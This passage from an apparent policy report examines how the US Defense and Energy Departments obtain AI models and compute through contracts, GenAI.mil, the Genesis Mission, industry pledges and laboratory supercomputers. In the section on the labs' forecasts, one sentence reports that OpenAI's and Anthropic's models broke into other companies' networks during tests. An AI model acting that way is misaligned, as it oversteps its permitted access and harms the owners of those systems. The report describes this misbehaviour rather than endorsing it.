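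Wright's plans depend on private providers even more. In April 2025 he proposed putting private data centers on federal land at 16 national laboratories, and said companies might pay partly in rent and partly by giving the host laboratory some computing time. The Department of Energy asked companies that month about suitable designs, lease terms and ways to collaborate. A later call for proposals required the winning company to finance, build, own and operate the site, according to MeriTalk. Progress has been uneven. The department has picked Amentum to develop a data center and power supply at Savannah River in South Carolina, but Microgrid Knowledge's *Amentum to Develop Co-Located AI Data Center and Power Infrastructure* reported no immediate timeline.

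Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has gone further with a machine called Lux, which it leases and runs itself. The laboratory provides the data, space, power and cooling, and its associate director Gina Tourassi calls the deal "a true co-investment model". National Compute, a new company, plans a fully private shared grid that combines capacity from several cloud providers and other owners, with a target of 2 gigawatts by 2030, according to Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*, citing Politico.

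| Proposal | Who owns the machine | Who runs it | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud (Sitaraman and Pascal) | The government | Government staff | The whole machine |
| Lux at Oak Ridge | Private partners | The national laboratory | Use of the machine during the lease |
| Private data center on federal land | A company | The same company | Rent, and possibly some computing time |
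| National Compute's grid | Several providers | National Compute | Capacity it buys, plus a planned gift of $100 million in credits |

Lux comes closest to joint ownership in practice, though the laboratory doesn't own it. A company that only rents federal land can use its data center for its own customers, except for any share it has promised to the laboratory.

The most informed case against the full public version is Glenn Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024). Lockwood, who has worked in government supercomputing and in the AI infrastructure business, thinks the main obstacle is hiring. Leading AI engineers can earn far more in industry, and he doesn't believe a sense of mission will make up the difference. He adds that most of the money would go to duplicating data centers, operations and model development that private companies already have. He points out that the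 Energy Department has worked with computer makers for decades without owning a chip company.

Oak Ridge's approach avoids part of this problem. A contractor, UT-Battelle, runs the laboratory for the department, and the lease means the department does not have to build a machine from scratch. But the department gives up some independence, because it must return to private suppliers when the lease ends. A team that can run a supercomputer also may not be able to train a frontier model. For that, the government would still need engineers from the AI laboratories, or a finished model from one of them.

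Lockwood also couldn't picture a successful technology company withholding a critical product from the government over a political difference, and asked for an example. Anthropic came fairly close in 2026 when it refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although it was still willing to sell Claude for other work. This supports Sitaraman and Pascal's argument. But the Pentagon solved the problem by hiring Anthropic's competitors, as Michael would recommend, far sooner than it could have built its own model.

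Public machines would also be much smaller than the companies' fleets. Wright has ruled out having the government build the biggest machines. The largest planned for his laboratories, Solstice at Argonne in Illinois, will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers*. Even if each chip counts as three H100-equivalents, that is less than a fifth of the compute OpenAI could use at the end of 2025. Opening such a machine to several companies would give them a place to work together, but it would not pool the chips they use for everything else.

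### Where the two views part

People who want a single project and people who trust contracts mean different things by "enough compute". Those who want a single project care about the share of the world's chips behind one model. Those who trust contracts see the government as a buyer, which needs only enough secure capacity to run a model that someone else has paid to train. Their disagreement depends on whether the government will ever need a training run larger than any company would attempt on its own.

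A joint training run may require chips that belong to different companies to work as one system. Somebody would have to connect data centers with different owners and make their software compatible, and buying four finished models does neither. This barely concerns Michael, because his suppliers have already linked the chips they train on.

The sharpest disagreement is over who directs the compute, and the answer depends heavily on how much time the government has. The Pentagon took about six months to move most of its classified work between suppliers, and that only involved changing customers' software. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's lead over its Chinese rival is two months. A government with several years could build up Cheng's allocation powers, test them in court and use them, but one with eight weeks would have only the rights already in its contracts and emergency powers that companies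 might challenge.

A single project gains when everyone uses the same methods, but Michael benefits from having suppliers that differ. One is faster, another is more careful, and one may agree to work that another refuses. If the laboratories shared all their models and methods, he could end up with four contracts for nearly the same model, and a flaw in one would probably be in all of them.

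## What the Defense Department's contracts with the laboratories provide

The Defense Department signed its main contracts with rival AI laboratories in the summer of 2025. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed up the military's adoption of AI, chose Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced on July 14 that each company's ceiling was $200 million and that they would develop "agentic AI workflows" for many kinds of mission. For example, an AI agent might search a database, compare what it finds and draft a report.

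Each contract is an other transaction agreement for prototypes, and Anthropic said its own lasts two years. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as a fixed amount paid from the department's research and development funds. OpenAI's agreement began on June 16, 2025, a month before the other three.

The department wanted OpenAI's prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and office work. OpenAI emphasised the office work, including helping service members and their families get health care, making better use of data on military programs and purchases, and defending computer networks. It said every use had to comply with OpenAI's policies. In Google's announcement, Kelly (2025) wrote that the department "may deploy" the company's AI, which leaves the choice to the department.

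Google's award has the clearest connection to compute. According to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, Google said the deal gave the Pentagon access to its TPU chips, software for managing AI agents, and an air-gapped version of its cloud, which has no link to outside networks. The department can run jobs on Google's chips as a cloud customer, but the deal does not by itself reserve any number of chips for it.

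CDAO mentioned compute only once in its announcement. It said it was working with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, to use federal buying power for AI and compute. For example, under an agreement Anthropic announced with the GSA in October 2026, agencies get 40% off Anthropic's usage prices and promise no minimum spending, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. But a customer that commits to no minimum has no obvious claim on capacity when chips are scarce.

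### What the companies agreed to supply

The department published little about the terms, so The Intercept, a news site, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. In September 2026 it reported on more than 400 pages, including the four original agreements and some later amendments. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an exchange of information that goes well beyond buying software.

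| What each company agreed to provide | What the department could provide in return |
|---|---|
| Prototype tools and access to its best language models | Benchmark datasets, which are sets of test problems, based on military tasks |
| Briefings on how its models perform and how AI is likely to develop | Briefings on military missions and threats |
| Feedback on the department's AI strategy | Its plans for adopting AI |
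| Training seminars, tabletop exercises and risk forecasts | |

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do at each stage. Google also agreed to brief the department on how America's adversaries use AI. Some of the companies' briefings would be classified.

The benchmark datasets help the companies adapt their models to military work. Suppose the department gives a company 500 intelligence reports and the conclusions experienced analysts drew from them. The company can see where its model goes wrong, adjust it and test it again. All four contracts describe this as "iterative refinement" of frontier models, for uses such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. If the adjustment requires more training, some of the company's compute goes into improving the model for the government. The company would still choose the chips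 and the method.

The forecasts could give officials early warning of what the next models can do, which laboratories usually know months before anyone else. The contracts describe them as a way to avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the laboratories' forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to stress risks that suit the companies. She would rather rely on independent assessors. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their own models broke into other companies' networks during tests, which supports her doubts about relying on the laboratories. Still, officials can compare the four competing forecasts.

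In an amendment dated February 27, 2026, OpenAI also agreed to place engineers inside the military to help employees set up and use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents showed the laboratories were much more closely involved than people had previously understood. This arrangement shares skilled people only between one company and its customer.

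None of the clauses that The Intercept quotes or describes supplies compute for a government training run, gives the department a model's weights to use as it likes, or requires two laboratories to work together. But the government redacted large parts of the documents, including the descriptions of deliverables added in newer versions of the contracts and an entire section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February amendment. The Intercept was also still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts.

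### The document that OpenAI calls a rejected draft

One of the released documents, an updated version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, suggests that the Pentagon wanted something closer to a model of its own. The company's deliverables include testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". Commercial models refuse many military requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

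OpenAI denies agreeing to this. A spokesman, Nate Evans, told the news site that the document appeared to be an early draft from the department, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* gives several reasons for caution about the denial. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and the one it received had no draft marking. A separate document that both sides signed on February 6 records OpenAI's agreement to a version called P00003. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours and, days later, said the document was not the final version. He promised the correct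 one but gave no date.

The draft explanation is plausible, since both parties to the contract now give it and the February 6 signature could refer to a later text with the same number. Only the correct document can confirm it. Even if the phrase about refusals was only in a draft, the heading on testing and refining Mission Models also appears in the February 27 amendment, which OpenAI did sign. The government redacted everything under that heading.

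OpenAI therefore seems to have agreed to do some work on special models for the military. Anthropic has a similar line of models called Claude Gov, and xAI promised a "family of government-optimized foundation models" for classified work. Each of these efforts adapts a different company's commercial models, whereas a merged project would presumably adapt one model using the best data and methods from all the companies.

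### About $2 million against each $200 million ceiling

When the department signed with OpenAI, it obligated, or legally committed itself to spend, $1,999,998. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the department expected OpenAI to finish in about a year, whereas the large headline figures of other big Pentagon technology deals often cover many years. This suggested that a large amount of money might follow quickly.

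It had not appeared in the contract's database entry nine months later. As of March 31, 2026, more than a month after the February 27 amendment put OpenAI's services on classified networks, HigherGov listed total obligations of $1,999,999. The department had added one dollar and moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027.

The other three companies started with the same sum. HigherGov's *HQ08832590013* lists $1,999,998 for Google, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same for Anthropic. HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* names AIQ Phase LLC, which is almost certainly xAI's contracting company, because its award has the next number in the series and xAI is the only one of the four announced winners without an entry under its own name. The four initial obligations came to just under $8 million, or about 1% of the combined $800 million ceiling. The entries for these three companies date from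 August 2025, so they would not include anything the department added later.

Outsiders have trouble checking for later payments. The public website USAspending.gov leaves out other transaction agreements, according to Jack Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. The government has also been moving the older database that listed them to a site that requires a personal login. Poulson found that OpenAI's largest federal payment on record came from a separate contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare organisation.

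HigherGov's *HB00012690001* lists that agreement at $3.5 million for one year from October 2025, all of it already obligated. It describes the work as "AI platform training", which most likely means teaching staff to use the product.

Some money also reaches laboratories through other companies, so the four awards do not include everything the Pentagon spends on these models. For example, the military's first classified use of Claude came through a partnership with Palantir, and payments for it may appear under Palantir's contracts.

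Federal AI contracts often have ceilings far above the amounts committed. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found $7.2 billion in obligated funds across the government and $91.8 billion in potential awards. Agencies had therefore committed about 8% of what they might spend, down from about 15% in 2024. The share for the laboratories' contracts is lower still, at 1%.

The small sums also make it less likely that the redacted pages provide for a large supply of training compute. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which is roughly $2 million every three and a half hours. A company might supply more than it charges for, to win later business or please an administration, but a fixed payment of $2 million would not pay for a frontier training run, though it could easily pay for prototypes, seminars and some engineers' time.

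### Eight companies on the classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the department opened its classified networks to more suppliers, announcing agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven companies the same day. Anthropic was not among them because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

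The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, which the department uses to decide which cloud systems may hold which data. A system needs Level 6 approval to process classified data. Level 7 has the strictest rules and covers top secret material. Ordinary sensitive but unclassified work needs only Level 5.

Emil Michael told CNBC that he wanted open-source suppliers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies. He named Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Both run data centers that can host other companies' models, as does Oracle's cloud business. OpenAI supplies models, as does SpaceX through xAI. Google supplies both models and infrastructure.

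Former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024, and it had not yet announced a commercial product when it signed, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Nvidia is best known for chips but also publishes its own models.

| Company | 2025 prototype award | May 2026 classified agreement | Model on GenAI.mil by September 2026 | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | Yes | Gemini | Models, chips and cloud |
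| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | ChatGPT Mil | Models |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Yes | Yes | Grok | Models |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | None | Models |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | No | Yes | None | Cloud infrastructure |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | None | Chips and open models |
| Reflection AI | No | Yes | None | Models still in development |

A classified network needs both AI laboratories and cloud companies as suppliers. A laboratory that has no approved data center can put its model on a cloud company's approved machines, but the two companies then have to cooperate to install and update it. Laboratories and cloud companies already do this commercially in the data centers that OpenAI rents. The arrangement doesn't require Google to show OpenAI how Gemini works or to lend it chips.

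Running models on networks with no outside connection puts more copies of them in secure places, because the weights must be on machines inside those networks. The department may then have a company's model running in a data center under its security rules, but that alone does not give it the right to retrain the model or pass it to someone else. Open models are an exception, because anyone can download the weights and modify them. If the department uses open models from Nvidia or another supplier, it could retrain them without the supplier's help, provided it had the staff and the chips.

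The Pentagon said the eight companies would "provide resources" to install their products at both levels, which could mean chips, software or engineers. DefenseScoop could not determine which companies already had approval to operate on the classified networks, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. An agreement signed in May therefore did not always mean that analysts had a working model that month.

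OpenAI had reached its own classified agreement two months earlier. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies. Even if the Pentagon did so, each company would still have a separate contract.

### GenAI.mil

Most Pentagon staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a website for unclassified work that the department launched in December 2025. The department planned to give access to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first, Google's Gemini was the only major commercial model available there. ChatGPT Mil and Grok were added on August 31, 2026, and all three are approved at Impact Level 5, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and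 civilian workers access*, described the rollout as part of a push to bring AI into everyday military work.

The number of users has grown quickly. The Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million in May 2026. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gave 1.5 million in June, and Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly 1.7 million at the start of July, more than half the intended users. However, the May figure counts everyone who had ever used the site, and they had sent only "tens of millions" of prompts in five months. That is roughly 3 to 15 prompts per person per month, as many as many office workers send to a chatbot in a day.

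The Pentagon said ChatGPT Mil, which is available through the site, would support document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Its main features are chat, files, shared projects and custom versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for one task, such as filling out travel forms. Officials promised to add features over time. Their list of main features does not include an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to a model, but xAI lists one in its general description of its government product. Without an API, a person has to start most jobs by hand instead of having a program send a model thousands of documents overnight.

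Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil can build agents. The official who told Vincent that the site was much slower to work with than Claude at home also said it couldn't. But the Pentagon said in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Both could be true if the official lacked a feature that others had, or if the Pentagon counted very simple tools as agents.

Some teams have built useful agents. Captain Ryan Hetrick leads a Pentagon task force that works with military units and builds tools on GenAI.mil and other platforms. He said an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent, for security at the 2026 World Cup, cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These are the team's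 own figures, from cases it chose to present.

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, expects large gains from using the models for routine paperwork, such as formatting talking points and filling in forms. She thinks staff will also learn the models' weaknesses faster if they can compare several answers to the same question. She says they will also need training, because people tend to trust automated answers too easily.

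### One customer with several suppliers

On the evidence so far, the department has bought separately from competing companies. The published terms mostly cover access to models and the staff time needed to make them useful, and they do not specify a number of chips. GenAI.mil can send one officer's question to Gemini and another's to Grok without any connection between Google's chips and SpaceX's. None of the terms published so far would pay for linking the companies' data centers.

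The department controls its own use of the models. It can drop a supplier, choose which model an office uses and ask for changes to a prototype. None of the publicly visible contract terms lets it interrupt a laboratory's training run to make room for a military job. Doing so would require another kind of contract or an emergency law.

The department is pooling its own data. Andrew Mapes, CDAO's deputy head, said in October 2026 that its leaders expect every part of the organisation to share data, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. CDAO's data program covers 800 sources and reaches about 3 million users, and Mapes said GenAI.mil was meant to bring AI models to that data. A merged project would have the same goal, but the department can achieve it without changing who owns the laboratories.

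Technical knowledge also moves from each company to the government. The Intercept describes no clause that shares one laboratory's briefings with another, and the companies would probably have refused to sign one. The department therefore hears from several rivals about what their models can do and what is coming next, while each rival knows in detail only about its own. This would give Washington some basis for choosing a laboratory if it ever decided to build a single project around one. The government would still have to obtain the other laboratories' chips, weights and training methods, which these contracts do not provide.

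## What the Energy Department and the Genesis Mission pool

The Defense Department's contracts mostly buy access to models. The Energy Department can offer AI companies more in return, because it has run some of the world's fastest supercomputers for decades. Its 17 national laboratories study subjects from nuclear weapons to particle physics, and thousands of outside scientists use their machines. The department can run a company's model on its own hardware, or give the company a site and a power supply for new hardware.

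### Company models on laboratory machines

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Microsoft helped with the work. Scientists at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, were to share the system. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network.

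Venado has about 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each roughly as capable as an H100. That is plenty for answering scientists' questions but far too few for training a frontier model. The agreement matters more because it put a copy of OpenAI's model on a machine that the government controls, so the company can't switch it off remotely.

Other companies made their own arrangements. Lawrence Livermore bought access to Claude for about 10,000 employees in July 2025. In February 2025, more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories spent a day trying OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on problems from their own research. The scientists could compare the rival products side by side without the companies having to work together.

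### The executive order and its deadlines

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order directs the Energy Department to build a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform" from its supercomputers and scientific data, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). In a closed loop, an AI model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory runs it, and the model uses the results to propose the next one. A chemist looking for a better battery material could run the loop overnight and examine the best candidates in the morning.

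The department calls the system the American Science and Security Platform. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes it as a combination of datasets, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories. These would sit inside an "American Science Cloud", which the department had not yet built in mid-2026.

The order set deadlines at 60, 90, 120, 240 and 270 days but named no budget, as Converge Digest pointed out. The department had to send the White House a list of at least 20 scientific challenges by January 23, 2026. It published 26 on February 12, according to Zhang (2026). The order only told the department to submit the list, not to publish it, so it may still have met the deadline.

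The department had until August 21 to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. On July 22 it promised the first research teams access to it, and FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* listed the platform's unveiling among the first year's achievements. The department therefore seems to have met the deadline, though getting the platform to work on one problem is much less than connecting all 17 laboratories.

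Less is public about the three deadlines in between, because the order called for lists, plans and reviews inside the government. By February 22 the department had to identify the computing power it could use, including what industry partners could offer. This list matters most for pooling, since it would show how many of the companies' chips the department expected to get. The department then had until late March to choose its first datasets and models and plan their protection from hackers, and until July 22 to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, said in January 2026 that teams were already attacking the system with AI to test its defenses, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*.

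In September 2026 Trump ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). When the Energy Department now describes "SI for science", it means ordinary AI tools, not the superhuman systems that Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo write about.

### Memoranda, a consortium and grants

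On December 18, 2025, the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, along with chip and cloud companies such as Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and CoreWeave. Of the five big frontier laboratories, only Meta is missing from the list. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called the agreements "24 new research partnerships". But the department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025), describes the signatories as "interested in collaborating" and says that some had active projects while others had only answered a request for information. It mentions no chips, payments or delivery dates.

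The announcement says that anything produced for the mission will be "architecture-agnostic", which means it should run on any manufacturer's chips. This would help with pooling, because some of the laboratories' new machines use Nvidia chips and others use AMD's, and a research tool that worked on only one kind could not run on all of them.

In February 2026 the department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring the partners together. TechWerx, an intermediary run by the nonprofit RTI International, administers it. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026), the consortium introduces members to each other, promotes funding calls and signs agreements. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing infrastructure and robotics. In July it had 41 companies, nonprofits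 and philanthropies as members, along with all 17 laboratories. By November about 70 organisations were participating, according to Gil.

The consortium gives the department one place to ask for compute, which is better than negotiating with dozens of companies separately. But the department describes no power to assign one member's chips to another member's project. A company can stay in the consortium and keep its chips for its own customers.

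The money comes with firmer obligations. In March 2026 Gil announced $293 million for research teams and gave them six weeks to apply, according to Swissinfo's *EEUU anuncia 293 millones de dólares para acelerar la innovación científica*. Phase I awards pay $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months, and Phase II awards $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*. Large teams had to include a private partner, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (2026).

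The department received more than 5,000 proposals and selected 278 in July. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 157 participating companies and 142 universities, but universities lead 168 of the projects and companies lead only 19. The largest project is a three-year, $60 million effort to use AI to build and run nuclear plants more cheaply.

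Even these awards were not binding when they were announced. The department warned that it could drop a selected team for any reason during negotiations. Once both sides sign, the team must do the research it proposed and the department must pay under the award's terms. Teams typically keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them.

In October the department added 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million and six Phase I projects, which brought the total to 297. UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, relaying a report in Science News, put the department's first-year total at $434 million. That total seems to leave out $320 million in awards from December 2025, mostly to national laboratories for building the platform. Most of the 297 projects have small nine-month grants, so many teams will have to win new money in 2027 to continue.

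Winning teams also get to use the platform. The department promised them AI agents, models and software from industry partners, and supercomputer time at its laboratories and partner facilities. The resources companies pledged could reach scientists this way.

### What the $2.4 billion consists of

In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from consortium members. On October 8 the White House announced $2.4 billion from 11 companies, and by November Gil was citing $2.5 billion. The October figure probably includes most of the July commitments, because the two together would exceed $3.2 billion, well above the total Gil cited.

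The table lists the October pledges from MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*, along with the terms that the companies or reporters have described.

| Company | Pledge | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | Over five years, for university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government |
| AMD | $500 million | Tools or credits; split unknown |
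| OpenAI | $200 million | Tools or credits; split unknown |
| Google | $150 million | An earlier $40 million pledge, from July, was for AI tokens and cloud credits |
| Anthropic | $150 million | Tools or credits; split unknown |
| AMP, Emerald AI | $100 million each | Tools or credits; split unknown |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | Up to this amount in cloud credits over three years, for projects the company selects from proposals |
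| Armada, Crusoe, Micron | $50 million each | Tools or credits; split unknown |

The companies promised credits and tools rather than cash, according to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*. The White House fact sheet does not give the delivery period, the division among agencies or the method of valuing the pledges. Amazon's $50 million, about 2% of the total, is the only pledge that is clearly all compute. Compute's share must be higher than that, since Google's credits and some of Nvidia's money will also pay for chips, but nobody outside the companies can say whether it is a quarter of the $2.4 billion or most of it.

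It is especially hard to tell how much of Nvidia's $1 billion will give scientists time on AI chips. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*, found that the company doesn't say how the money splits between its three uses. Funding for quantum computing research may be valuable, but it doesn't give fusion scientists access to those chips.

The dollar values may also overstate what the donors are giving. If Anthropic counts its $150 million at ordinary prices, a federal agency could buy the same amount of use for $90 million under the 40% discount the company has already agreed with the government. Credits in dollars also buy less compute as prices rise. After a 30% increase like the one in 2026, the same credit buys about 23% fewer chip-hours.

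Credits don't guarantee that chips will be available when a scientist needs them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (2026) that cloud capacity is already scarce and that it's unclear how the companies will reserve any for researchers. Amazon will apply its credits to contracts that agencies already hold, so a scientist who wins them will probably queue with Amazon's other customers. Even if every dollar went to compute, the eleven companies' pledges would equal about half of what OpenAI alone spent on research compute in 2024.

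### The new machines

The department has a firmer claim on the chips in its laboratories' own supercomputers. The table lists five of the most important, with the dates the department and its suppliers gave when announcing them in 2025.

| Machine and laboratory | Chips | Who provides it | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | First half of 2026 |
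| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Partnership with Nvidia and Oracle | No date in the announcement |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X, number not given | Private partners own it; the laboratory leases and runs it | Early 2026 |
| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number not given | The government buys it from Hewlett Packard Enterprise | Delivery in 2028, users in 2029 |
| Doudna, Lawrence Berkeley | Nvidia Vera Rubin, number not given | The government buys it from Dell | 2026 |

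Doudna will serve NERSC, the Berkeley computing center that about 11,000 researchers use. Scientists apply for time there and at Oak Ridge, and reviewers divide it among hundreds of projects. Nvidia is also supplying new systems at Argonne and at Los Alamos, where some of the work is classified.

Doudna and Discovery are traditional government purchases, in which the laboratory decides what it needs, companies bid, and Congress pays for the machine over several years. Lux came about much faster. Oak Ridge expected to have the leased machine running within about six months of the announcement.

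When the department announced its $1 billion partnership with AMD for Lux and Discovery, one of its officials told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and that both sides would share the computing power. Such a deal helps a vendor that has chips but no site with the power to run them, but the government gets to use fewer chips than the announced total.

How the laboratory and the vendor divide a machine affects how large a job the laboratory can run. Suppose the vendor installs 10,000 GPUs and keeps 40% of the capacity, leaving the laboratory 72,000 of the 120,000 GPU-months in a year. If the vendor keeps 4,000 particular GPUs, the laboratory can never run a job on more than 6,000. If they divide the calendar instead, the laboratory can use all 10,000 at once for a little over seven months, which is much better for training a large model. Argonne's machines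 also come from a public-private partnership, so some of Solstice's 100,000 GPUs may not always be available to the laboratory's scientists.

Other companies may follow the same model. An unnamed White House source told the New York Times that Nvidia, AMD, HP and Dell had agreed to build facilities inside national laboratories, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The consortium that shared supercomputers in 2020

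The department has pooled compute with private companies before. In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department, the National Science Foundation and IBM set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave free supercomputer time to scientists studying the virus. Gil, then head of IBM's research division, helped found it. The consortium started with 16 systems with a combined speed of about 330 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). It grew to 43 members and about 600 petaflops. Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part alongside national laboratories, universities and NASA.

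Scientists applied through one website. A panel judged each proposal's merit and urgency, and another group matched the successful ones to suitable machines, often within days. Each team then worked directly with the machine's owner. Nobody tried to link the systems into one, because the teams' jobs were independent.

The consortium supported roughly 100 projects. A Duke University team used Microsoft's cloud to simulate two patients sharing a ventilator, and other teams searched for compounds that might block the virus. The projects produced results quickly, but the consortium is hard to credit with a treatment, since the main vaccines and antiviral drugs came from other programs. Late in 2020 the organisers began to favour projects that could help patients within six months.

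The members were willing to lend a small part of their computing capacity for an emergency that everyone recognised, and they could stop at any time. The Genesis Mission asks for a longer commitment to a much wider set of goals, from fusion power to pediatric cancer. Its pledges are also harder to check because they are sums of money, whereas in 2020 the members listed actual systems, so anyone could add up the petaflops. In 2021 a federal working group drew up a blueprint for making the 2020 arrangement permanent, as a National Strategic Computing Reserve that the government could call on in a crisis.

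### Gil's account of the first year, and the complaint about money

Gil's main complaint in November 2026 was a shortage of funding, which he told FedScoop was keeping the mission from having the impact it should. He thought the mission was making good progress, pointing to the growing consortium and the $2.5 billion from industry, but said a huge amount of work remained to get old datasets ready for AI. At an event that MeriTalk co-hosted during a supercomputing conference, he said he wants scientists to have so much compute that only their imagination and ability limit them.

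Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion budget for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft bill would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. In November the department was still running on the previous year's funding levels, under a stopgap law due to expire on December 11.

Some scientists think the mission is already taking too much money. Almeida (2026) reported that nuclear physicists learned in March that their program budgets would fall by about a third, even though Congress had refused to cut the department's Office of Science. He blamed an internal transfer to Genesis. Almeida writes for Granted AI, which sells software to grant applicants and so has a commercial interest in scientists worrying about funding. But IFP, which has no such interest, also found that most Genesis money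 came from the department's regular budget, with some from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law.

In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. He can point to Office of Science funding, which reached $8.4 billion in 2026, and to a record operating budget of $9.8 billion for its ten laboratories, both reported in Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission*.

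These totals show that the department's science budget as a whole did not collapse. The nuclear physicists could still be right, because one program can lose a third of its money while the total rises. The $320 million awarded in December 2025 is less than 4% of the Office of Science's funding, but it could badly hurt a few programs if it all came from them.

Scientists outside the Energy Department have a similar worry. Riddle (2026), *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, reported that Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, learned in January that a federal program he relied on was ending, and later won Genesis funding. He said he was fortunate that his laboratory already developed AI algorithms. A scientist whose work was equally good but had little use for AI might not have found replacement funding. Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science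 official, welcomed the Genesis grants but worried that the president was also proposing to cut the National Science Foundation by 55%, according to Liu (2026), *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

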